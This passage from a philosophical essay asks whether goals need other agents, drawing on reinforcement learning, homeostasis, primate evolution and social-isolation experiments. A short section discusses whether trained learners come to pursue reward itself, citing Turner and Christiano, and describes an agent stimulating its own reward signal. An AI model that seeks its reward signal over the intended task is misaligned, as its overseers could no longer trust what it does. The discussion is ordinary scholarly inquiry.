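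The learner has to discover these numbers. At first it values every move at zero and wanders until it happens to unlock the door and eat. After each move it calculates R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), the reward it just received, plus the discounted value of the best move now available, minus the value it had given the move it made. It then corrects that last value. If it corrects by the full difference, its first meal raises the value of eating to 100. The next time it unlocks the door, a move worth 100 is available, so the value of unlocking rises to 90. On the run after that, the value of carrying the key to the door rises to 81. If it makes the same moves on every run, the fifth meal completes the table.

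This makes the key valuable, but stored values alone may not be enough for a goal. If the programmer moves the key across the room, a learner that has only stored values will keep visiting the old spot until enough unrewarded visits have lowered that spot's value. It behaves like the rat that turns right wherever the experimenter puts it down.

Other learners do better, such as R-Max, an algorithm Butlin describes. It keeps one table of where each action leads and another of how much reward each situation brings. It then looks a fixed number of steps ahead and begins the most rewarding sequence of actions. If the lock jams and its tables include a window, it can switch to the window without first trying and failing to climb through. It can also make trade-offs. Suppose it is at the locked door without the key, can eat only once, and has a snack within reach. Fetching the key is worth 65.6,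 so it will take a snack worth 70 but ignore one worth 60. R-Max meets nearly all the requirements of the working test, with no other agent involved.

### Hunger as a distance

The food in this example is always worth 100, even to a learner that has just eaten. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014), the reward depends on the state of the body. Homeostasis is the process of keeping things like temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each has an ideal level, called its set point. Keramati and Gutkin use Hull's word "drive" for the distance between the current level and the set point, and define an outcome's reward as how much it reduces that distance.

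Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and an animal is at 60. A meal that adds 20 reduces the distance from 40 to 20, so the reward is 20. If the animal is at 95, the same meal takes it to 115. The distance grows from 5 to 15, so the reward is −10, which makes the meal a punishment.

If drive is simply the distance from the set point, a meal that doesn't overshoot is worth the same to a starving animal as to a slightly hungry one, which seems wrong. Keramati and Gutkin therefore allow a more general drive, D = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m), where hᵢ is the level of one bodily variable and hᵢ* is its set point. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the distance, and the meal is worth 1,200 at level 60 but only 400 at level 80. Needs also compete, so if the animal at level 60 is also 40 short of water, the same meal is worth about 614, roughly half as much. This fits evidence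 that calcium deprivation reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus and that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

The definition avoids a circle that had troubled theories of learning, in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. Bodily stability is something that an observer can measure separately. Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximizes its discounted rewards thereby minimizes its discounted distances from the set point. If D₀ is the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later ones, each reward is the difference between one drive and the next, and the terms can be regrouped:

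r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can only get more reward by making the later drives smaller. This depends on discounting. An animal at 60 could go straight to 100, or it could starve itself down to 20 and then eat until it reaches 100. Without discounting, both routes earn 40, because the larger meal makes up for the fast. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route still earns 40, but the detour earns −40 + 0.9 × 80 = 32.

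A learner of this kind can also act before a shortage occurs. In one experiment, animals received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had apparently learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin found that a simulated agent learned the same response because it reduced the total deviation from normal temperature.

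A solitary learner has no parent to keep it away from danger, but it can learn to avoid fatal states without ever reaching one. In another simulation, 100,000 agents each started 30 units from the set point, knowing nothing, and moved up or down one unit at a time. On average they settled at the set point, and over 1,500 moves none of them went further than 61 units from it. A long run of moves in the wrong direction is unlikely by chance, and each step back towards the set point is rewarding. This protection is incomplete, since at least one agent would have died if the fatal limit had been 60 units.

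*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews later versions that learn from camera images and control whole bodies, including a physical robot. In simulation, agents that began with only bodily needs learned to walk because they had to move to reach food. Yoshida and colleagues add that combining this system with rewards for curiosity could improve exploration.

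### Where the signal could come from without a designer

Keramati and Gutkin chose the set points for their simulations, while those of animals presumably evolved. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto instead used a blind search to find rewards. They separated fitness, a score for how well an agent's whole life has gone, from reward, the signal the agent learns from during that life. They tried thousands of reward functions, let agents live and learn under each one, and looked for the function that led to the highest average fitness.

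Each agent lived alone in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. In one experiment, food was in one corner and water in another, and these locations changed from one life to the next. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 on each step. The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps.

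The best reward function penalized thirst, whereas one that simply copied fitness would reward eating and ignore thirst. It gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every function that beat the best eating-only one also made being hungry and thirsty worse than being only hungry. Agents with much larger thirst penalties stayed well watered but spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

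The first experiment leaves some doubt about how far the reward had moved beyond fitness, because drinking was always a means to eating. The other, more striking experiment put two boxes in the grid. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. The paper calls the food prey, although it escapes by a fixed rule and makes no choices. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no behaviour could raise fitness during that time.

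The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less when one box was half-open (−0.01) than in most other situations (−0.05). Agents with this function learned to open boxes before there was any food in them, so they must have found opening boxes rewarding in itself. When the food appeared, they collected it at a nearly constant rate from the start, while agents whose rewards matched fitness still had to learn to get food from boxes.

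The researchers still chose what counted as fitness, and they let rewards depend only on hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes, so the search could not have found a reward for anything else, such as being in a particular place. They also did not test whether the agents would try another route to a box if the first was blocked. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where rewards can come from than about whether these agents had goals. But it does suggest that a process that does not select directly for opening boxes can produce agents that like opening them, even if no agent ever meets another. If company had raised fitness, a similar search could have found a reward for company, and innate social drives may have evolved in this way.

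### An ideal agent with no neighbours

AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximizing agent, is also alone by definition. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes it as a single agent that exchanges actions, observations and rewards with one environment. The agent considers every computer program that could be producing what it has seen so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step, assuming that it will also choose well later.

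Some of those programs describe worlds with other agents, whose behavior AIXI would have to predict just as it would have to predict the weather. But AIXI's definition doesn't require other agents. Armstrong notes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that AIXI works with whatever reward signal it is given, which he takes to support the orthogonality thesis for ideal agents.

AIXI shows that a solitary reward-maximizer is conceivable, but we can't conclude much about real learners from it. No computer could run AIXI, and it stands outside its world, so nothing that happens there can damage it. Its reward also comes from the environment, and the theory doesn't explain why it gets that reward signal rather than another.

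### Is reward what the learner wants?

The argument so far relies on a learner's rewards as a guide to its goals. The computer scientist Richard Sutton went further in his 2004 reward hypothesis, quoted in Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. He proposed that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a signal the agent receives.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a learner but need not become what the learner aims at. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the processes that led to it, such as spotting rubbish and heading towards it. The robot might later work out what the button does, but Turner sees no reason for it to start seeking button presses, since it has never acted to get them. If the bin is in a blue room, the robot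 also sees blue walls whenever it succeeds, but we wouldn't expect it to make seeing blue walls its goal. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main aim.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, disagreed in a comment on Turner's essay. If a system understands its world well, choosing whatever will bring reward should earn more than doing the task, so he expected training to favour that policy over time. Steve Byrnes took a middle position. He thought a learner whose task and reward have always coincided might come to want the task, the reward or both, and that it is hard to say in advance which. A contributor to the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* rejects Turner's claim even for the simple algorithms Turner had in mind, arguing that training can produce another learning algorithm inside the first.

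The solitary learner would have a goal whether it ended up wanting charge or the signal that charge produces. A more serious possibility is that it would want neither. Turner expects systems partway through training to consist of rules of thumb triggered by particular situations, and Christiano agrees that learned policies probably don't purely optimize anything. A lone learner could then collect plenty of reward without having anything that passes the working test for a goal. That would be a reason to give it a model of its world and the ability to plan, as R-Max has, but it's hard to see why it would be a reason to add other agents.

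De Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes in *Evidentialism about Reward* that reward signals are evidence about what is valuable, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. On this view, an agent that stimulates its own reward signal creates something like an optical illusion, which it can discount once it knows the source. A solitary agent could do this too. For example, it might jam its charge gauge at "full", notice that it still slows down, and give the gauge less weight.

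### Whose goal is it?

Another objection is that the learner has an aim, but the aim belongs to whoever supplied the reward. Sripada gives this some support in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. He argues that a designer or biology must fix the reward function in advance, and that the agent can't revise it by learning, because it is the standard for whether learning has succeeded. Adding a higher reward function to select among lower ones doesn't help, because the higher one must also be fixed in advance.

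But if people learn this way, they are in the same position, because biology supplies their reward function. Sripada concludes that such agents aren't truly morally responsible for what they do, but he doesn't conclude that they have no goals. In his account, the reward function determines what matters for the agent and what it seeks for its own sake, which is about all a final goal requires.

The designer's goal and the agent's can also differ in content. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat the choice of an agent's internal goals as a problem in its own right, and claim that a well-chosen internal reward can help a limited agent do better by the designer's standard. In the boxes experiment, for example, the score counted only meals, yet the best agents found it rewarding to open boxes. If a designer gets one thing by building an agent that pursues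 another, the agent's goal is hardly the designer's.

Butlin offers a different reply, which builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that agency requires learning. An action belongs to a system when the system produces it because of what it has learned about the consequences. A robot that follows a programmed route through a maze has learned nothing, so the purpose of its route is the programmer's. If a robot learned the route through its own successes and failures, the purpose would more plausibly be its own. Butlin accepts the odd consequence that if a programmer trained a second robot simply to copy the learner's choices, only the learner would be an agent, even if the two behaved identically. The working test is based on behaviour, so it would treat them alike.

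A reward for staying charged also differs from a reward for stacking stones. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that set points aren't arbitrary, because the agent's ability to function depends on them, and an agent that neglects its needs becomes less able to meet them. The solitary learner needs charge to keep acting, whatever its programmer chooses to reward. If it were rewarded for running its battery flat, it would soon be unable to pursue that goal or any other. This argument is weaker for a simulated agent whose "battery" is a number that the programmer can reset.

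None of these replies lets the learner influence its own rewards, and if Sripada is right that learning can't change them, the learner may struggle to acquire new final goals. The replies do suggest that the rewards need not come from an agent, since a blind search can produce them. Singh and colleagues ran such a search on creatures that lived alone, whereas the rewards of real animals evolved among mates, rivals and predators.

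## Did wanting evolve as a response to other agents?

Animals may have evolved the ability to want things only because they had to deal with one another. If so, other agents were once necessary for wanting, even if a solitary animal can now want things without them. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, although it is mainly about primate intelligence and only secondarily about what primates want.

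### Crusoe's island before Friday

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked what apes use their intelligence for, since he didn't expect animals to keep abilities far beyond what they need. Apes solve hard reasoning problems in laboratories, but he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of reasoning on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play.

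One possible answer is that they have to invent ways of getting food and staying safe. Humphrey compared this to Robinson Crusoe's life before Friday arrives, when all of Crusoe's problems are practical. He doubted that such problems require much creative intellect, because animals can usually solve them by trial and error or by copying. Chimpanzees, for example, catch termites by poking probes into termite mounds. When the researcher Geza Teleki tried it, he could not work out in advance which probe to use, where to put it or how to twiddle it, so he had to experiment and mimic an experienced chimpanzee named Leakey.

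Humphrey thought of the alternative while looking at laboratory monkeys in nearly empty cages. They had no objects to explore, but they lived in groups of eight or nine, and he realized they had each other to manipulate. Similarly, he thought, Crusoe's life becomes difficult when Friday turns up. Friday reacts to what Crusoe does, so Crusoe has to consider his own possible moves, Friday's replies to each, and his own replies to those. If each man always has three options, looking two exchanges ahead means considering 81 sequences. Humphrey compared this to chess, but added that social players must be ready to change their tactics "and maybe" their goals. For instance, Crusoe might start by wanting Friday's fish, learn that Friday will share it in return for help with a canoe, and end up caring about the canoe.

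Humphrey also explained why social life would keep pushing intelligence upwards. An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding community, so if outwitting them brings more food or more mates, heritable cleverness spreads and the next generation has cleverer rivals to outwit. He called this process a ratchet. Physical challenges, such as crossing a river, don't get harder as animals get better at them. He expected the ratchet to stop when social life took up too much time, since an animal that socializes all morning has to be at least twice as productive in the afternoon.

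Humphrey's examples of easy practical lives come from social animals, which weakens his argument. Young chimpanzees can copy older ones, and the group protects them while they experiment. An animal with nobody to copy would have to discover termite fishing for itself, and in riskier tasks its mistakes could kill it. Foresight might therefore be more useful to solitary animals than Humphrey allowed. He acknowledged in a postscript that orang-utans seem highly intelligent without having complex societies, and that wolves may have complex societies without being highly intelligent, but he thought nobody yet had good enough measures of intelligence or social complexity.

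The ratchet also depends on wants that already exist. Humphrey's primates compete over food and mates because they want them, and cleverness makes them better competitors. So even if he was right about intellect, animals could have had goals long before they had complex societies. His argument better supports the claim that other agents supply new goals, because it includes what he called sympathy, a tendency to identify with a social partner and make the partner's goals partly one's own. Through a partner, a sympathetic animal can pick up goals it would never have come across alone.

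Humphrey thought that people extend this give and take to things that aren't agents. A gardener adjusts her care to how the roses are growing, which in turn depends on her earlier care, and he saw a similar exchange between a potter and clay. If he was right, a castaway could find many new projects in clay and seedlings partly because her ancestors evolved among other people, an inheritance that a solitary learning program lacks.

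### Beliefs for a hostile world

In *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays* (2001), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that explaining why beliefs evolved doesn't automatically explain preferences. An animal could represent its world in detail while a simple hierarchy of drives controlled what it did with those representations. Sterelny therefore treats motives as a separate problem and asks what use an animal would have for a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes.

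Sterelny developed his answer in a 2003 book, *Thought in a Hostile World*. Spurrett (2015) sets out and criticizes the book's argument in *The Natural History of Desire*. The argument starts with animals that respond to a single cue in a single way. A cockroach runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air, which may come from a striking toad. This arrangement takes few resources, but other animals can exploit it. Some predators lure fireflies by copying the flashes that fireflies use to find mates. Reed warblers, which risk raising a cuckoo's chick, protect themselves by combining several cues, including an egg's size, colour and shape and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo near the nest. If an animal can also use such combined information to guide more than one kind of behaviour, Sterelny counts it as having something like a belief.

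On this account, other agents did much to bring about beliefs, but as competitors, predators and parasites rather than as companions. Both storms and these agents can be hard to predict, but only the agents can evolve to look harmless.

Sterelny thinks that the parts of an animal's body, unlike separate agents, mostly succeed or fail together. They therefore gain nothing from misleading each other, and natural selection should make the signals between them clear and reliable. If thirst reliably indicates a shortage of water, a drive to drink when thirsty is enough, and a stored ranking of drinks would add little. When drives conflict, a built-in order of priority can decide between them. He therefore expects most animals to manage with drives alone, and attributes preferences only to hominids and perhaps a few other species.

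He thinks some goals, including social status, are too complex for a drive. The blog post *Drives and Preferences* (2005) explains that a drive needs some sensation to respond to, and no pattern of sensations is common to all the situations that raise a primate's status. An animal might rise by grooming the right ally, winning a fight or avoiding one. To pursue status, it has to represent its social relations more abstractly. The forum post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* similarly points out that people carry out years-long plans to gain prestige, which suggests that many of them want status itself rather than the sensations that usually come with it.

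Pursuing status requires other agents, but some equally abstract goals don't, such as preparing a shelter before the first storm. A cave, a hollow tree and a heap of branches look very different, and the animal can't yet judge a shelter by how dry it feels inside. If status is too complex for a drive, preparing shelter in advance may be too, and even a solitary animal could benefit from doing that.

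In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, the philosopher David Papineau (2004) doubts that there is a sharp line between drives and preferences. Sterelny distinguishes preferences by four features: they free an animal from immediate rewarding feelings, they can concern the outside world, and the animal can both learn new ones and rank them. Papineau finds similar features in drives, or finds that they differ only in degree. The male sex drive, for example, concerns a change in the outside world. Many birds and mammals also learn new wants. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark and will learn other behaviour to do so, although the value fades if food stops following.

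Papineau thinks that apes value more things than gulls do because they can represent more things, not because they have a special kind of motivation. This suggests a way to combine his view with Humphrey's. If rivalry made primates better at representing the world, it would also have widened the range of things they could want. Other agents would then have helped produce new goals, but wanting itself would not have required them.

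### How readable is the body?

David Spurrett accepts much of Sterelny's account of belief but thinks the body's internal states are harder to detect than Sterelny supposes. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors that normally respond to digestible sugar. The response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body, so the same signal can mean different things. Temperature receptors are spread unevenly. According to Spurrett, the human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks and chin have about four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine these signals to tell whether the body is too cold, much as the warbler combines cues about an egg.

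Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, adds that there is some conflict within bodies. Genes in the same animal can have different interests, and any large animal houses other organisms, some of which might benefit from interfering with its signals. This would give other living things a role in the evolution of preferences even in an animal that lives alone. But the point about receptors doesn't depend on this conflict, because a robot without parasites can still have a gauge that responds to more than one thing.

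Even with perfect signals, an animal would still have to choose what to do. A cold animal might shiver, move somewhere warmer or huddle with others. Nearly all food contains some water, so eating can relieve thirst as well as hunger. Suppose an animal's thirst is 5 and its hunger is 4. A waterhole would remove the thirst, while a patch of fruit would remove the hunger and 3 points of the thirst. If the animal acts only on its strongest drive, it goes to the waterhole and relieves 5 points of need, but if it adds up the benefits, it goes to the fruit and relieves 7. If a leopard is lying near the fruit, the animal also has to weigh danger on the same scale.

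Spurrett concludes that preferences evolved because they help animals choose efficiently among actions with different kinds of drawbacks and benefits. Bumblebees seem to do something like this when they accept more heat in return for sweeter food. A fixed priority between avoiding heat and feeding would not explain why their choice depends on how sweet the cooler food is.

Spurrett means something simpler by preferences than Sterelny does. Preferences in his sense rank the available actions by expected reward, and the animal need not picture an outcome or reason about how to reach it. Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* argues that such preferences could even have evolved before beliefs. The argument relies on reinforcement learners that have no model of their world but still learn which action brings the most reward in each situation. The learner with only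 stored values was one of these. It kept looking for the key in its old spot, so an agent can have preferences in Spurrett's sense and still do badly on the working test for a goal.

Spurrett also warns that programs of this kind often get a lot of help with perception. A chess program may be given the position of every piece, whereas an animal has to work out what it is looking at. His argument therefore shows that preferences without beliefs are possible, but leaves open how often they evolved. The argument requires surroundings that vary in ways that matter to the animal, and an animal that can respond in several different ways, but it doesn't require a second agent.

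### Preferences as a way to save effort

The philosopher Armin Schulz offers another explanation that could apply to a solitary animal. In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, he argues that representing goals is useful mainly because it reduces the effort of making decisions, not because it lets animals do things that reflexes never could. His earlier paper *The benefits of rule following* (2013) describes the benefit as not having to memorize a large set of links between states of the world and actions.

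For example, an animal might live in a square field divided into 36 patches, with shelter in one of them. If it relies on reflexes, it needs a stored response for each of the other 35 patches, and it may have to change many of them when the shelter moves. If it represents the shelter as the place to reach and knows where it is, it can choose steps that bring it closer. When the shelter moves, the animal only has to update the shelter's location.

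Working things out takes time and attention, so Schulz expects it to be worth doing where the right response depends on many different perceptions, changes fairly often and is easy to calculate. One of his examples is an ape deciding which coalition to join. The ape may face a great variety of gestures and faces, but it can often decide by considering just a few things, such as the coalition's size and its own rank. Schulz lists spatial and causal problems alongside social ones, so companions are only one of the things that could make preferences worthwhile. A lone animal on a shore where food moves with the tides might also benefit from them.

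It isn't clear that the saving is real, however. In a review of Schulz's book *Efficient Cognition*, the philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that an animal with reflexes doesn't look up its responses in a table. One of Schulz's examples reduces 16 behavioural dispositions to eight, but this establishes a saving only if someone can compare the resources needed to maintain a reflex with those needed to store and use a representation. Drayson thinks that Schulz may be right but needs a measure of cognitive efficiency. Her objection makes it less certain that preferences evolved to save effort, but it doesn't give us any more reason to think that they require other agents.

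### Group size, diet and the primate brain

Biologists have tested social explanations of intelligence by comparing species. If group life favoured cleverness, species with more complicated societies should tend to have larger brains for their body size. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 groups of related primate species and found that those living in larger groups had a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues analysed more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

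Part of the difficulty is that related species resemble each other, so they aren't independent evidence, and researchers correct for this in different ways. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, list 17 earlier studies with conflicting results. They object that the most common correction assumes brains adapt instantly when a species changes its diet or way of life. Their own model lets brain size move gradually towards whatever suits a species' circumstances.

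A study of 128 species found that both diet and social life affected brain size. A shift to eating mostly leaves led to relatively smaller brains, while a shift to a more complex society led to relatively larger ones. The best model combined diet, mating system and group size, and explained 31% of the variation in brain size that remained after allowing for body size. Body size accounts for around 80% of the variation, so these factors explain about 6% of the total.

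Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses and concluded that some of the conflict arises because studies measure brain size differently. Social behaviour correlates with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. They also question DeCasien and colleagues' diet data, which they say disagree with other published figures and use inconsistent categories. Dunbar has a stake in this dispute, but *Why big brains?* (2021) also found some support for both sides. Diet appeared in all of its best-fitting models for primates, and whole-brain size was also linked to two measures of sociality. Among carnivores, the evidence favoured ecological explanations.

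Social life therefore probably contributed to the growth of primate brains, but brain size is poor evidence about motivation. A bigger brain might help a monkey remember where figs ripen, or which companions are likely to attack, without giving it anything new to want. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that leaf-eaters have smaller brains because of the energy needed to digest leaves. If so, part of the difference in brain size between species comes from how much energy they have available and has little to do with the problems they use their brains to solve.

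Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist, wrote in 1990 that we know essentially nothing about how our cognitive abilities evolved and may never know much. Browne, who quotes him in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, considers this too pessimistic, partly because of Sterelny's work. Even so, although brains can be compared across living species, nobody has a comparable measure of how many things a species wants.

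### Octopuses at play

Solitary animals provide more direct evidence. Octopuses live mostly alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so the young grow up without parental care. In 1999, Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson reported giving a floating pill bottle to each of eight giant Pacific octopuses. Two of them repeatedly blew jets of water at the bottle, pushing it away until the tank's current carried it back. In 2006, Michael Kuba and colleagues reported play-like behaviour in common octopuses given Lego blocks.

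Blowing a bottle around a tank brings no food, mate or safety. If the octopuses were playing, a species can evolve an interest in doing something for its own sake without living in a complex society. But only two of the eight played with the bottle, and a tank offers less to do than a reef. The experiment also didn't test whether an octopus would find another way to move the bottle if its jet stopped working, so it is better evidence that the animals found the activity rewarding than that they had a goal.

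Octopuses that live alone, like the *Portia* spiders, still have prey, predators and mates, and so did their ancestors. Sterelny's hostile-world account therefore applies to octopuses, even if Humphrey's ratchet doesn't. All animals live by consuming other organisms or what those organisms produce, so we can't use any species to find out what would have evolved in a world without other living things.

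Solitary animals can also face opponents that adjust their own plans. According to a reader's comment on *Drives and Preferences*, campers in Californian parks began hanging their food from high branches to keep it from bears, and the bears mostly stopped raiding the campsites and started looking for ropes in nearby trees.

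## What happens to motivation when animals and people are deprived of company?

Researchers can take company away from an individual and see what it then wants, though they can't rerun evolution without other living things. The results depend on the individual's age. An adult who spends a day or a month alone, like the castaway, already has many goals, so isolation mainly tests whether they last. An infant's case is closer to lifelong isolation. It has hardly begun to form goals, so isolation may affect which ones it ever has.

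### A day without people

In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and colleagues (2020) asked 40 adults with active social lives to spend ten hours alone, without email, social media or fiction. On another day, the same people went ten hours without food. After each session, they looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and, for comparison, flowers while in a brain scanner.

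Thirty-six of the 40 participants felt lonelier after the isolation. On a scale from 0 to 100, their craving for company averaged 66, compared with 80 for food after the fast. The team focused mainly on a part of the midbrain where many cells release dopamine, a chemical that helps to signal what is worth pursuing. In the parts of this region that respond most to reward and novelty, social pictures produced a stronger response after isolation than after fasting, while food pictures produced a stronger response after fasting.

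The similarity to hunger is less clear than the title suggests. When the team defined the region by anatomy instead, its response to social pictures was not reliably stronger after isolation. A program trained on fasting participants' brain responses to tell food from flowers could also tell social pictures from flowers after isolation, but it was right only 54.2% of the time, compared with 53.4% on an ordinary day. Relative to that day, deprivation didn't clearly raise the response to what participants had gone without. Instead, isolated participants responded less to food, and fasting participants responded less to social pictures. One strong need may weaken others, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. But the isolated participants could eat all day, so perhaps they just weren't hungry.

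The participants looked at pictures and rated their cravings, but they didn't have to work for company or give anything up for it. The experiment therefore shows that they wanted company, but not how much they would have done or given up to get it.

*Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* (Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of isolation and fasting. Thirty women each spent three eight-hour days in a comfortable laboratory room. On one day they had a meal and a 30-minute call with friends or family every two hours. On another they had only the meals, and on the third only the calls. Isolation raised their loneliness by 13 points out of 100 and their desire for contact by 14. Fasting raised their hunger by 33 points and their desire for food by 35. After adjusting for how widely the answers varied, the effect of fasting was still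 almost twice as large.

Isolation and fasting had much more similar effects on energy. On a scale from 4 to 20, the women's sense of energy fell by 1.7 points during isolation and by 1.3 during the fast, and they became about equally tired. This is odd, because isolation doesn't deprive the body of calories. Boredom explained only part of the drop in energy during isolation, and neither the women's stress hormones nor their own ratings of stress went up. The women also reported less motivation in general. Isolation therefore seems to create a new want while leaving people with less energy to pursue anything.

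The same team followed 87 adults in Austria, Germany and Italy during a COVID-19 lockdown, using questions sent to their phones. On days without any conversation, people were about 4 points lonelier out of 100 than on other days, but their desire for contact was 3 points lower. Their energy fell only if they lived alone or were especially sociable. Stijovic and colleagues suggest that lonely people may see others as more threatening and so avoid them. However, the researchers didn't choose which days people spent alone, so some people may have been alone because they already didn't feel like talking. The laboratory result is better evidence of how isolation affects the desire for company, because the experimenters chose the day people spent alone.

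### Social homeostasis

Researchers use the term social homeostasis for the idea that animals regulate company much as they regulate food or warmth. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, company is another variable with a set point, which is the amount of contact the animal prefers. Too little contact feels bad, more is rewarding because it makes up the shortage, and the craving stops when the animal has had enough. If this is right, being alone gives a social animal something to want, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that goals need company.

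The best evidence comes from mice. Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated adult sisters for up to five days and then reunited them (*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, 2025). The longer the mice had been apart, the more time they spent together afterwards, although the effect stopped growing after the fifth day. One hour of contact satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

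Liu and colleagues also found cells in the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger and thirst, that were active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when its companion returned. When the researchers switched these cells on with light, mice that already had plenty of company sought more. The longer the stimulation lasted, the more contact they had afterwards. The mice also avoided the part of the cage where the light came on, so the state that drove them towards others was apparently unpleasant.

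Nine years earlier, *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* (Matthews, Nieh and colleagues, 2016) had reported the same combination in another brain region, the dorsal raphe. Dopamine cells there received stronger input after male mice had spent 24 hours alone. Moving a whole group of mice to a new cage had no such effect, so the change was not just a response to unfamiliar surroundings. Stimulating the cells made mice spend more time near another mouse, but mice stimulated while alone avoided the place where it happened. Silencing the cells prevented the usual rise in sociability after isolation but made no difference to mice that had been living in groups. An isolated mouse therefore seems to seek company partly to escape a bad state, much as a hungry animal looks for food.

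These experiments don't fully apply the working test for a goal, because nobody blocked the mouse's path to its companion to see whether it would find another route. They show that how strongly a mouse seeks company depends on how much it has had recently, as is true of food.

Other recent results fit the theory less well. Hiyoshi, Matsushita and Watabe (2025), in *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation*, kept adult male mice alone for three days. The mice then spent more time near a stranger than group-housed mice did, especially in the first two minutes. They had also eaten more while alone, although they should have eaten less if one need crowds out another. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin signaling in the ventral tegmental area mediates social isolation-induced craving*, isolated male mice for a week and found a stronger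 craving for contact in adolescents but not in adults. This disagreement may not mean much, because the two teams used adults of different ages and different lengths of isolation, and Hiyoshi and colleagues compared only eight mice with eight others. Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, report that the effect of short isolation depends on the sex of the mouse and the situation.

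Chang and colleagues' adolescent mice still craved contact after three weeks back in a group, although on a simple homeostatic account those weeks should have satisfied the craving. Their social motivation had become stronger but also less discriminating, since they were worse at recognizing a mouse they had already met and slower to lose interest in it.

Short isolation may even strengthen goals unrelated to company. Tomova, Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, left 40 people aged 16 to 19 alone for up to four hours. Afterwards, the participants decided more quickly whether to do hard button-pressing for points, and they got better at learning which of two slot machines paid out. These effects were stronger in those who felt lonelier. But everyone had already done the tasks on an ordinary day before the isolation,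 so practice could explain some of the improvement.

The need for company also varies between animals of the same species. Liu and colleagues tested six strains of laboratory mice. The FVB strain sought far more contact after isolation than the others, while two strains showed only a weak effect. The FVB mice were going blind, but restoring their sight made no difference, so the cause was something else in their genes. If genes can change the need this much within one species, an animal could presumably inherit almost none of it, as some solitary species may have, and being alone would then not leave it short of company.

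### When isolation goes on

Short and long periods of isolation tend to have opposite effects on laboratory animals. The review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that acute isolation (less than a week) promotes friendly behaviour, while chronic isolation (more than two weeks) makes behaviour more antisocial.

In *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice*, Grammer, Dryer and colleagues (2026) kept adolescent mice alone for four weeks. They then put each mouse in a chamber connected by a narrow tunnel to another mouse's chamber. The isolated mice made fewer friendly approaches than group-housed mice, hesitated more in the tunnel and often froze when the other mouse sniffed them. When they did approach, the other mouse was usually facing away.

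A mouse that stays in the tunnel may no longer want company, or it may want company but be afraid. Grammer and colleagues found some evidence that the desire for company and fear are separate. Four weeks alone had changed both how often mice approached others and how fearful they were. Silencing one small brain region in group-housed mice reduced their approaches without making them more fearful.

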